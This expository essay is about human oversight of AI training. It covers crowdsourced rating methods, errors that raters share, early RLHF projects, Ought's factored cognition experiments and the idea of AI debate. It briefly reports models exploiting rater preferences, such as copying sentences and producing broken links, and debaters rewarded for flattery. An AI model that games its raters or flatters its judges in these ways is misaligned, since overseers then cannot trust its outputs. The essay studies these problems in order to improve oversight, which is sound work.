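How much lost skill matters depends on what happens when the machine fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. For a process that can fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. A developer whose agent breaks a test version of a website can stop the agent and restore an earlier copy. A bank whose payment system fails may have to keep part of it running while someone diagnoses code that no employee wrote. The bank therefore has a much stronger reason to pay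 its engineers for regular practice without AI, even though they will finish less work while practicing.

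## Getting reliable ratings from many people

An engineer who reviews an agent's code usually works alone, and nobody may notice her mistakes until something breaks. When people rate answers to train a model, a developer can give several of them the same question, compare their choices and cancel out some of their errors. Researchers had studied how to do this long before AI companies needed it, first with medical records and later on websites that pay strangers for small tasks.

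### What crowdsourcing researchers had learned

The best known of these websites is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a researcher posts a task for a few cents and anyone who qualifies can take it. Crowdsourcing researchers developed steps for getting usable answers from people they never meet. They write instructions with examples, recruit workers with a good record on earlier tasks, and often give them a short qualification test. They mix in check items with known answers, much as airports add stored images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Then they ask several people to label each item and combine the labels. Some researchers also split a large task among many workers, but in rating work each person usually judges a whole item.

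Several of these steps exist because some workers barely try. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) paid 58 workers five cents an article to rate the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles and suggest improvements. Nearly half of the 210 suggestions were useless, such as "None" or the same comment pasted under every article. Eight people produced 73% of the suspect responses. The workers' ratings correlated at 0.50 with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

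The researchers then changed the form. Before rating an article, workers had to count its references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords. Useless responses fell to 2.5%, and the median time per article rose from 1.5 minutes to 4.1. Cheating convincingly now took about as much work as answering honestly, and honest workers knew something about the article by the time they rated it. The correlation with the administrators' ratings rose to 0.66, but with only 14 articles that increase could easily be chance, so the drop in useless responses is the firmer result.

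The better data came at the workers' expense, because the pay stayed at five cents and a typical worker's earnings fell from about $2 an hour to about 73 cents. Raising pay doesn't reliably improve quality. In an early experiment on identifying people in images, very high rewards attracted more inefficient and dishonest workers.

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether several non-experts could replace one expert. They collected ten labels for every item in five language tasks, and paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels. In one task, workers scored headlines for emotions. On average, pooling four workers' scores matched the experts' consensus as well as a single expert's scores did. Matching one expert took two workers for anger and nine for surprise, and even ten workers fell short on fear. In another task, workers chose which meaning of "president"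 fitted a passage. The crowd and the expert answer differed on only one of 177 examples. On that example, the workers had voted nine to one against the expert answer, which turned out to be wrong.

Anyone who reads English carefully can do these tasks, but people rating AI answers may have to judge medical advice or code that they could not have written. Four such raters will not necessarily judge as well as one doctor or programmer.

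### Noise and shared mistakes

Voting works because careless people make different mistakes. If each of five raters is right with probability p, and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five raters are right. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the terms are about 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

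Averaging many people's ratings does not remove systematic error, which is a mistake that many raters share. Suppose raters compare two scripts for clearing old files, and the neater one also wipes the backups. Each rater has only a 20% chance of noticing, and those who miss it choose the neater script. The majority of five raters will then pick the safe script about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single rater.

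| Raters per item | Ordinary items (each rater 70% right) | Misleading items (each rater 20% right) | Batch with 10% misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 78% | 10% | 72% |
| 5 | 84% | 6% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 1% | 83% |

Overall accuracy, in the last column, keeps rising as a developer adds raters, so she might think the extra money is well spent and not notice that the labels on misleading items are becoming almost certainly wrong. No number of raters can raise this batch's overall accuracy above 90%.

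Agreement rates do not reveal the problem either. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 58% for the ordinary items and 68% for the misleading ones, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would trust the less accurate labels more.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

A majority vote counts everyone equally, although some raters are much better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to measure each person's reliability without knowing the right answers. They were working on patient records, which contain many errors of measurement and where the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters' error rates. Toloka, a crowdsourcing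 company, includes it in its software. It works like this:

1. Make a first guess at the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each rater's error rates, such as how often she calls a dangerous script safe and how often she calls a safe one dangerous.
3. Use these rates, and how common each label is, to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
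4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For example, suppose three people label scripts as safe or dangerous. Ann matches the majority on 95% of them, and Bob and Carl on 70% each. Ann then calls a script dangerous while Bob and Carl call it safe. A vote would label it safe. But if the two labels are equally common, and each person errs equally often in both directions, the odds that Ann is right are

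(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.70 / 0.30)² = 19 ÷ 5.4, or about 3.5 to 1.

This is a probability of about 78%. In the next round, the method counts Ann's answer on this script as 0.78 correct, and Bob's and Carl's as 0.22 correct each. It raises its estimate of Ann's reliability a little, lowers its estimates for Bob and Carl, and then recalculates all the labels.

Measuring the two kinds of error separately matters when dangerous scripts are rare. If 5% of scripts are dangerous, a rater who calls everything safe without looking is right 95% of the time, and a formula that used only her overall accuracy would treat her as one of the best raters. The method with separate error rates gives her answers no weight, because she says "safe" just as often when a script is dangerous as when it is safe.

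Snow and colleagues used a similar formula but estimated error rates from items that experts had already labelled. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on one task and 3.4% on another.

The Dawid–Skene method still assumes that raters err independently given the true label. If four out of five raters miss the deleted backups in script after script, the method treats the fifth as unreliable and gives her ratings less weight. Expert labels can correct this, but only if the experts label some of the scripts that mislead ordinary raters.

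### How the first feedback projects did it

Four early projects, three of them by OpenAI, show which of these steps AI companies used. OpenAI first trained models to continue stories and summarise text (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). It then returned to summaries with stricter quality control (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). Its third project built InstructGPT, a model that follows general instructions (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Anthropic described its chatbot project in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

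| Project | Raters' task | How the team chose raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Pick the best of four Reddit summaries | Hidden check items | 46% between raters, 38% with researchers (guessing gives 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pick the better of two Reddit summaries | Paid training, then minimum speed and agreement with researchers | 72% between raters, 73–77% with researchers (guessing gives 50%) |
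| Ouyang and colleagues | Rank four to nine answers | Four-part screening test | 73% between raters |
| Anthropic's project | Pick the better of two chatbot answers | Spot checks of workers' writing | 63% with researchers (guessing gives 50%) |

In the 2019 project, raters shared a preference that the researchers had not intended. When three freelancers compared the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries people had written, the majority preferred the model's 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the post, which it did 71% of the time. Raters had some reason to prefer the copied summaries, since the researchers judged 26 of 30 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only on human-written examples. The researchers had instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They also suspected that some raters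 mainly checked for copying because it was faster.

The quality checks could not catch this. Scale AI, the company that managed the freelancers, had trusted workers label sample items, kept the ones they agreed on, and mixed those into the real work. These items can expose inattentive workers, but not a preference that the trusted workers share.

The raters also had no way to raise an alarm. One night, a coding error reversed the training signal. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

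Stiennon's group responded by working much more closely with raters. They paid raters by the hour, answered their questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. Before reading the original post, raters also wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss.

For comparisons with enough labels, a majority of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for one rater. Averaging out random errors would produce a similar gain. If every comparison had a right answer and people erred independently, 72% agreement would mean that raters and researchers were each right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three raters would then agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. This calculation is crude, and it would not reveal mistakes that raters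 and researchers share.

Even so, the group usually collected only one label per comparison, to get through more of them. This is defensible because the second model, which learns to predict raters' choices, trains on tens of thousands of comparisons and so averages out much of the error in individual labels. If mistakes are random, a new comparison probably improves the model more than a second label on an old one. Stiennon's group found that discarding low-confidence labels made the model's predictions worse, and that leaving out the raters who agreed least did not help. However, the model learns mistakes that raters share just as readily, and a developer with one label per item cannot see where her raters disagree.

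Ouyang's group also collected only one label for most comparisons, because of the cost. Their roughly 40 contractors had passed tests of how well they recognised offensive content and how closely they agreed with the researchers. A second group, who took no screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time. The screening may have been useful for other reasons, but it did not make the raters more consistent.

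The instructions could also cause systematic errors. The researchers told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers, and the researchers suspected this instruction was partly responsible.

Anthropic relied more on its workers' own judgment. It picked people whose conversations with the model were varied and well written, guessing that they would also judge answers well. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Clicking a link would have exposed the mistake, but most of the workers were paid per task, so every check cost them money. When workers told Anthropic that a slower version of the model was reducing their earnings, it raised their pay.

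None of the three OpenAI papers cites Dawid and Skene, Snow's group or Kittur's. The researchers may still have known the work, and some of the expertise evidently came from the contractors, since Scale AI's hidden check items were standard crowdsourcing practice. Ouyang's group mentioned HCI only to call the design of rating screens "an interesting human-computer interaction problem" for later research.

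This history weakens the complaint that AI risk philanthropy neglected careless and inconsistent raters. Companies had strong commercial reasons to deal with that problem and could buy much of the solution from contractors, so donors would have added little by paying for it. Research on mistakes that raters share was a better use of their money, because a company that monitors agreement rates may never notice those mistakes. In its 2021–22 call, Open Philanthropy asked for techniques to improve human feedback, and in its 2025 call it asked for projects in which people's assessments were wrong in important ways.

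### When raters have good reason to disagree

The methods above all assume that each item has one right answer. The computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty have argued that this is often false, and that disagreement can signal an ambiguous item or badly drawn categories. On this view, averaging the labels throws away information.

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a way to preserve disagreement among raters in their 2022 work on "jury learning". Their system learns to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer chooses the mix of people on a simulated jury, and the system combines their predicted labels. A company that filters abusive messages could, for instance, reserve seats for members of the groups that receive the most abuse. Ouyang's group similarly wrote in 2022 that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target, and that text affecting a minority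 might call for more weight on that minority's ratings. But they could not have done much of this with one label per comparison.

Developers can raise agreement without improving their labels. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of safety ratings, used 70 full-time workers hired through a data company. The workers and the researchers disagreed about how an AI assistant should handle subjects such as gun control, and about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful. The paper attributes this to the researchers' own criteria, which were too simple. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to about 90%. Clearer criteria raise agreement by removing real confusion, but they can also raise it by teaching raters to report the researchers' view of gun control instead of their own.

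Choosing easier comparisons also raises agreement. Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs of summaries and 65% on the hardest. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a developer who aims for the highest agreement may end up with comparisons that teach a model only superficial lessons.

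Qualification tests often use easy pairs too. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, 50 people judged ten pairs in which the two answers were easy to tell apart. The researchers required at least nine correct and hired 16 of the 50, at $16 an hour. On the real comparisons, agreement ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the kind of request. The qualification test was probably good at removing inattentive people, but it could not show who would judge difficult cases well.

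Talking to raters may help separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. When Stiennon's researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of their earlier disagreement must have come from oversights or different readings of the task, although some people may have given way to a colleague.

Ziegler's group suggested asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is best. Two raters might disagree about the worst problem but each accept that the other has found a real one. This should suit safety work better than voting. If one rater out of five points to a line of code that deletes the backups, the other four can check it and see that she is right, whereas a vote would have overruled her. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues did something similar at OpenAI for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They often had a second rater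 give detailed feedback on the first rater's work and let the first reply.

### Raters who ask an AI, and AI raters

Crowdsourcing methods assume that the answers come from people. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an older task in which Mechanical Turk workers summarised the abstracts of research papers. From keystroke records and software trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer raters may turn to a chatbot, but cheating is harder to detect because it leaves no text to analyse. Chatbots have improved a lot since 2023, so the temptation is now stronger.

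This weakens voting because the copied answers share the same errors. Suppose two of five raters use the same chatbot, roughly the proportion in the study, and that the chatbot and the other raters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is then right 78% of the time, compared with 84% for five independent raters. The developer has paid for five raters but gets the accuracy of three independent ones. If three of the five use the chatbot, the majority always matches its answer, so voting adds nothing.

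The usual safeguards can also fail when raters use chatbots. The Dawid–Skene method would treat two people who always agree as unusually reliable and give them more weight. Kittur's countable questions worked because a fake answer took as much effort as a real one, but a chatbot can now count references and suggest keywords in seconds. A good chatbot will also pass hidden check items. If the chatbot is more accurate than the people, the labels may improve, but a company that believes it is collecting human preferences would be training its model partly on another model's answers.

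Another response is to hire specialists, such as doctors and programmers. This addresses one cause of systematic error, because many items mislead only people who lack the relevant knowledge. In the earlier example, one programmer who is right 70% of the time about the dangerous scripts would be far more useful than eleven ordinary raters whose majority is right 1% of the time. Ouyang's group generally told contractors to skip evaluations they were not qualified for, so expert subjects probably received little feedback. Some contractors, however, used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they could not read.

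But specialists have blind spots too, as with the radiologists who missed rare cancers and the analysts who adopted their agent's suggestions. They are also expensive, so a developer will be tempted to buy only one opinion per item. She then can't tell how often two specialists would disagree.

The third option is to replace raters with a model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method in which a language model generates the feedback by applying written rules. An AI rater costs little, does not get tired, and can be much better than people at some judgments, as Anthropic's automated check was at stopping dangerous commands.

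An AI rater's mistakes are largely systematic, so asking the same model five times is more like asking one person five times than asking five people. Using several different models helps only if they have different weaknesses, which is doubtful when developers train them on much the same text. AI ratings also depend on how a developer asks for them. The survey cites evidence that asking for scores and asking for rankings produce significantly different preferences in both people and AI.

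Researchers often judge an AI rater by how often it agrees with people, as *HREF* does. This is a sensible test of ordinary judgments, but it favors an AI that makes the same mistakes as most people over one that notices the deleted backups. A model trained on the AI rater's ratings may also learn to exploit those mistakes.

To find out who is right about misleading items, a developer needs answers that do not depend on first impressions. She could run both scripts on a copy of the server and see which one destroys the backups, or give a specialist a whole day with each. These checks are too slow for tens of thousands of comparisons, but a few hundred would be enough to estimate how often the crowd, the specialists and the AI raters are each fooled, and whether the same scripts fool them.

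## Splitting a hard question among many people

A rater who cannot judge a whole script may still be able to tell which folder one line deletes. If developers could split every hard judgment into pieces that small, they would need fewer specialists and fewer days of checking. Between 2018 and 2020, a non-profit called Ought ran experiments with human participants to see how far this could go. AI risk funders gave Ought nearly three times the total of the smaller grants listed earlier, so it is a good case for studying why they funded research with people.

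### A person with a hundred copies

Factored cognition was Ought's name for answering a hard question by splitting it into small ones, each solved by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. You would probably fail. Now suppose you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who each work for 15 minutes but so fast that you get their answers at once. You could do much more, and more still if each copy could hand out tasks to 100 copies of its own. With both layers, 10,101 people, including you, would work on your question for a total of about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, although nobody would think for longer than 15 minutes.

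The idea came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wanted to use it to train AI. His method, iterated distillation and amplification, works roughly like this:

1. Train a model to answer small questions the way a person does.
2. Give a person many copies of the model, so that together they can answer harder questions.
3. Train a new model to imitate what the person and the copies produce together.
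4. Repeat with the new model.

At each round, a person oversees training with the previous model's help, so in theory the overseer is always more capable than the model being trained. If the process worked perfectly, the final system would behave like a person who consults copies of themselves, each of whom consults further copies.

This could make a large answer trustworthy because every step would be small enough for a person to check. A false or dishonest answer would have to go wrong at a particular step, where somebody could catch it. But that assumes people can split hard questions without losing anything important. Suppose line 4 of a script sets a folder name, and line 30 deletes whatever is in that folder. Someone who sees only line 30 will take it for routine tidying. Whoever splits up the question has to realise that someone must read the two lines together.

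Critics also raised a problem that would appear only in very large systems. People pass on the answers that convince them, so a persuasive mistake may move up through the layers more easily than a correct but dull answer, even if everyone is trying to help. Defenders replied that copies of one person would have fewer conflicting interests than the staff of a real company, and could do far more checking.

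In 2018, AI models were too weak to do open-ended reasoning of this kind. Ought used people in place of the model.

### Question trees and relays

Ought (2018) described its first two sets of experiments in a December progress update. In the first, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, in a web app called Mosaic. Each person saw one question in a "workspace", usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or write smaller questions for others. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies AI risk) and similar organisations, so they were probably more able and motivated than most people.

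The group solved only a few of the questions. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. Ought was confident that the group could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also decided to limit how many characters people could read and write instead of limiting their time, because the 90-second limit made them frantic.

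In the other set of experiments, each programmer worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, then passed their notes and code to the next person. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four.

Ought could not tell whether splitting the work caused these poor results. Each problem got only about 70 minutes on average, when one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, and some of the players could not have solved the problems at all. The individual failures are more informative. In the longest relay, 41 players worked on one problem, and a one-line bug survived to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. Other players inherited ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading. Players made the most progress when a predecessor had left them a self-contained job,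 such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Ought concluded that it had mostly learned how to run such experiments.

### Judging answers without reading the text

In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting the work of producing answers among people to splitting the work of judging them. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability from small steps. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Developers can also use judgments of which of two answers is better to train a model.

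Participants judged answers to questions about a review, such as what the critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts who had read all of it proposed different answers, one honestly and the other to trick the judge. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each reply started a new round in which another judge decided which expert's reply was honest.

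By October 2019, more than 60 people were working a total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. On one question, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without finishing. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but participants mostly found tricks that suited album reviews. It decided that its own staff would have to design the strategies. It also realised that even skilled participants make mistakes, so several people would have to do each small task and vote.

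### The film review experiment

Ought (2020) tested a simpler version in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims, each supported by quotations. A second employee added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

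Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and collected 2,722 judgments. It compared three versions of each argument.

| What judges saw | Share of claims classified correctly | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations, judged separately | 69% | 42% |

Quotations clearly helped. Splitting the argument further got one more claim right, but that could easily be chance, and some judges in that version also saw more text. In the last version, the method accepted ten true claims and only one false one, which is the right balance if accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one.

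However, Ought had already seen the data when it chose how to combine the judges' estimates and how high the result had to be for a step to pass. Other reasonable choices gave accuracy as low as 55%. Ought called the method "brittle in its current form", even for arguments with only a few steps.

The average argument in the last version had 4.2 steps, and judges accepted 42% of the true claims. If they accepted each sound step with the same probability q, independently of the others, then q^4.2 = 0.42, and q is about 81%. A harder claim might need a 20-step argument, and at that rate judges would accept fewer than 2% of true claims. To accept 90%, they would have to accept 99.5% of sound steps.

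Asking more judges about each step would help if their errors were random. But Ought's judges shared a tendency to believe what they read, and on average rated most steps as more likely true than false, even when the claim was false. The best results in the last version therefore came from ignoring the average and almost giving the most sceptical judge a veto.

The judges also missed things because the evidence was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. No short quotation could show that the characters were older, though the review as a whole made it clear. In eight of the nine false claims that got through under one typical setting, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. An employer might have the same problem with the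 script, because line 30 gives the reader no reason to check line 4.

Ought acknowledged other weaknesses. The same employees chose the claims and built the arguments, they knew the purpose of the experiment, and some judges saw several steps of one argument. Ought planned to test deeper arguments and longer texts next, but its own list of work on factored cognition has nothing between this report, in January 2020, and a programming library and tutorial in September 2022. The alignment writer Wei Dai later commented on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, calling the results not very conclusive and asking what had happened to the promised follow-up.

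### What crowd researchers already knew

Researchers in human-computer interaction had been splitting work among strangers for years. In 2010, Michael Bernstein and colleagues built Soylent, a word processor add-on that sent text to workers on Mechanical Turk for shortening and proofreading. Roughly 30% of the answers to open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, and others made changes nobody had asked for. To fix this, the team developed find-fix-verify, which splits the work into three stages done by different people. The first group marks passages that need work, and the program keeps those that several people marked. A second group rewrites them, and a third votes out the bad rewrites. The proofreading tool caught about two-thirds of the errors in test passages.

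CrowdForge, which Aniket Kittur and colleagues published in 2011, dealt with larger jobs. To write an encyclopedia article, one worker drew up an outline, others each collected a fact for one heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated the results above articles by individual workers and about level with Simple English Wikipedia. A researcher had designed this split, whereas Turkomatic, a 2012 system by Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann, let workers decide how to divide a job, much as Mosaic did. This was only partly successful without supervision, but the results improved substantially when the person who wanted the work corrected the plan.

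In 2017, Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine reached the most sceptical conclusion. They followed 22 workers in six online teams building web software with fixed workflows. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when they learned something new. The researchers argued that all sufficiently complex work needs such changes, so fixed workflows may never handle it.

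Machine learning researchers could easily have come across some of this work. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (2016), the notes for a tutorial at their largest conference, pointed them to crowd-powered writing and editing.

Ought's 2019 update and its film review report mention none of these systems. Its researchers knew about crowdsourcing and considered it a useful source of evidence, but thought it only superficially similar to factored cognition. They were partly right. Soylent's designers had to cope with lazy and overeager workers, whereas Ought's judges faced an expert who was trying to deceive them. Ought also hid the wider context because it wanted steps that a machine could imitate, and an employer who just wants a good article has no reason to do that.

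Even so, Ought seems to have learned from its own experiments several lessons that were already available in crowd work research. Its 2019 conclusion that several people must do each task repeats a premise of find-fix-verify. Its finding that participants do not invent good ways to split a question resembles Turkomatic's result from seven years earlier. In October 2019 it assembled a review board of ten academics to improve its experiments, which suggests that it saw the need for outside expertise. If it had started with such advice, it might have reached the film review design a year sooner. But probably nothing in the crowd work research would have solved the problem of missing context, which Retelny's results suggested was fundamental.

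### Why donors paid for it

The institutions that funded Ought explained most of their grants.

| Funder | Date | Sum | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | May 2018 | $525,000 | Important and neglected approach to AI safety; trust in Christiano's judgement; flexible plan; signs of a well-run organisation |
| Future of Life Institute | 2018 | $225,000 over two years | To test Christiano's method with people in place of AI |
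| Long-Term Future Fund | 2018 | $10,000 | Interesting approach and strong team; a small sum because hiring held Ought back more than money did |
| Long-Term Future Fund | March 2019 | $50,000 | The same, and to give Ought more sources of funding |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2019 | $1,000,000 over two years | Relevance of factored cognition to alignment |
| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | $1,593,333 | Same pros and cons as before; a committee set the sum |

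These grants come to about $3.4 million. Ought (2020) also reported $900,000 from Christiano, $150,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $100,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* gives the fullest account of a funder's reasons. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, planned to ask each year about hiring, research, software and testing, and about whether other researchers were building on the work. He would lean strongly towards renewing the grant if progress looked impressive to Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers, who included Christiano. Academic papers would be a bonus. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives few further reasons.

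The Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), its published record of the 2018 grant to Owain Evans at Oxford, states that people would serve "as stand-ins for AI". Ought had the same aim, and planned to automate its participants' work step by step. So the donors were paying for evidence about an alignment method, which only human participants could provide at the time. The stated reasons for the funding did not include finding out why people make mistakes when they supervise AI.

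The case also counts against the theory that these donors simply regarded human research as too soft or too slow. They paid for staff, custom software and eventually thousands of hours of participants' time, and Open Philanthropy increased its support twice while the results were still inconclusive. Their support depended on a link to an alignment idea they already took seriously. A human factors laboratory that applied in 2018 with a study of tired reviewers could have offered only two of the four reasons on Open Philanthropy's list, a flexible plan and a well-run organisation.

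Trust in one person also mattered a great deal. Christiano had invented the method, advised the largest funder, gave money himself and later sat on Ought's board. Giving his own money suggests that he believed in the work, and Open Philanthropy openly relied on his judgement. But because so much depended on him, the grants are weaker evidence of broad interest than their number suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) noted that Ought got almost all its money from two sources, presumably Open Philanthropy and Christiano. The fund wanted to help change that, and hoped that its first grant would show others what kind of organisation it was likely to support.

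### From people to language models

Ought had always meant to replace its participants with machines. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split up questions that take several searches to answer. The system answered about 30% of them correctly. On estimation problems, such as the weight of all the world's beards, the model chose the same steps as people only 15% of the time. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was far better at following examples, and Ought began to build Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Ought first presented Elicit as a tool for forecasters and later aimed it at people who read scientific papers.

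Funding then moved toward Elicit. Longterm Wiki lists a $5 million grant in May 2022 for building it, more than three times Open Philanthropy's largest grant to Ought. In September 2023, Ought announced that it had made Elicit a separate public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Ought 2023). Ought sold the new company the intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept a stake. Christiano, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision as independent board members, with an outside valuation. Elicit raised $9 million from investors and reported more than 200,000 users a month.

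Elicit keeps part of the original idea by breaking a literature review into finding papers, extracting key information and organising it. A user can check an extracted number against the paper. But ordinary use of a product does not reveal how often users miss its mistakes, and the spin-off left nobody at Ought whose main job was to find out.

Splitting tasks works better with models than it did with Ought's participants, at least where the steps are known. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic problems with nested brackets. It solved 66% of the simplest problems when it worked step by step and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of brackets, it solved 17% and 2%. Working in steps helped at every level, but mistakes still accumulated, as they would have for Ought's judges.

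Better models and voting can nearly remove that last problem. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small commercial model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With 20 discs, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received only the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and chose one move. The program repeated the call until one choice was far enough ahead of the others, and it made no errors. No group of people could do this at a reasonable cost. But the researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to split the problem, which is what Ought's participants failed at.

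Hiding the context still reduces accuracy when the model has to split the question itself. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model break questions into smaller ones and answer each without seeing the rest. Its written reasoning then showed more faithfully how it had reached its answer, which is what an overseer wants, but it kept only some of the accuracy gained by reasoning through the whole question at once. A developer who cares mainly about performance will therefore let the model see everything, which will make its reasoning harder for reviewers to follow.

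These experiments measured whether models answer correctly, whereas Ought wanted to know whether someone who sees only a small part can tell a good answer from a bad one. With the script, a model could check every line separately at almost no cost. But somebody would still have to notice that lines 4 and 30 belong together, and Ought's judges were worst at noticing what was missing.

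## Experiments with people judging AI that knows more than they do

In debate, a second AI has a reason to tell the judge what the first one left out, because that is how it wins. The judge still has to decide which AI to believe. Since 2018, alignment researchers have run experiments on how well people make such decisions, and in several of them people played the part of the AI.

### The call for social scientists

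Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued for such experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Developers who train AI on human judgments need those judgments to be good, but people are biased, know little about most subjects and have limited time. Finding out how much these limits matter requires studying people, and most AI safety researchers had a background in machine learning, which did not prepare them to do that.

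In 2019 no model could argue about a hard question in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people stand in for the AI until one could. HCI researchers had long used a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person plays the computer. Irving and Askell did not plan to hide the substitution. An experiment with two human debaters and a human judge needs no machine learning, and the judge is the part of the system that will not improve when models do.

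They also listed what makes a good test question. The experimenter must know the right answer, the judge must not, and a false answer must sound plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge but be unable to write out a full proof within the debate. The judge also needs a few facts that she can check. If only the debaters saw a coin flip, for example, debating the result would not help her judge who was right.

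OpenAI, where Irving and Askell worked, announced in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) that it was hiring social scientists to run these experiments full time. It is unclear how many it hired. Askell later co-authored an Anthropic experiment in which people questioned a chatbot that knew more than they did, and Irving went on to help lead a Google DeepMind team that built AI assistants for raters.

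### How a debate works

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate in 2018. It has four steps:

1. Two copies of a model receive a question and give different answers.
2. They take turns to argue, and each can attack the other's claims.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so the model improves by playing against itself, much as AI systems learned to play Go.

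In a debate, a model gains nothing by calling a script safe if its opponent will point out that the script wipes the backups. The method therefore depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

How well debate works also depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected that a judge who follows arguments and changes her mind when someone points out a bias would reach better answers with debate than alone. But they suspected that a judge who accepts whatever confirms her views would reward debaters for flattering her, and training would then produce more flattery. They thought there might be a threshold of ability between these outcomes, and did not know whether most people were above it.

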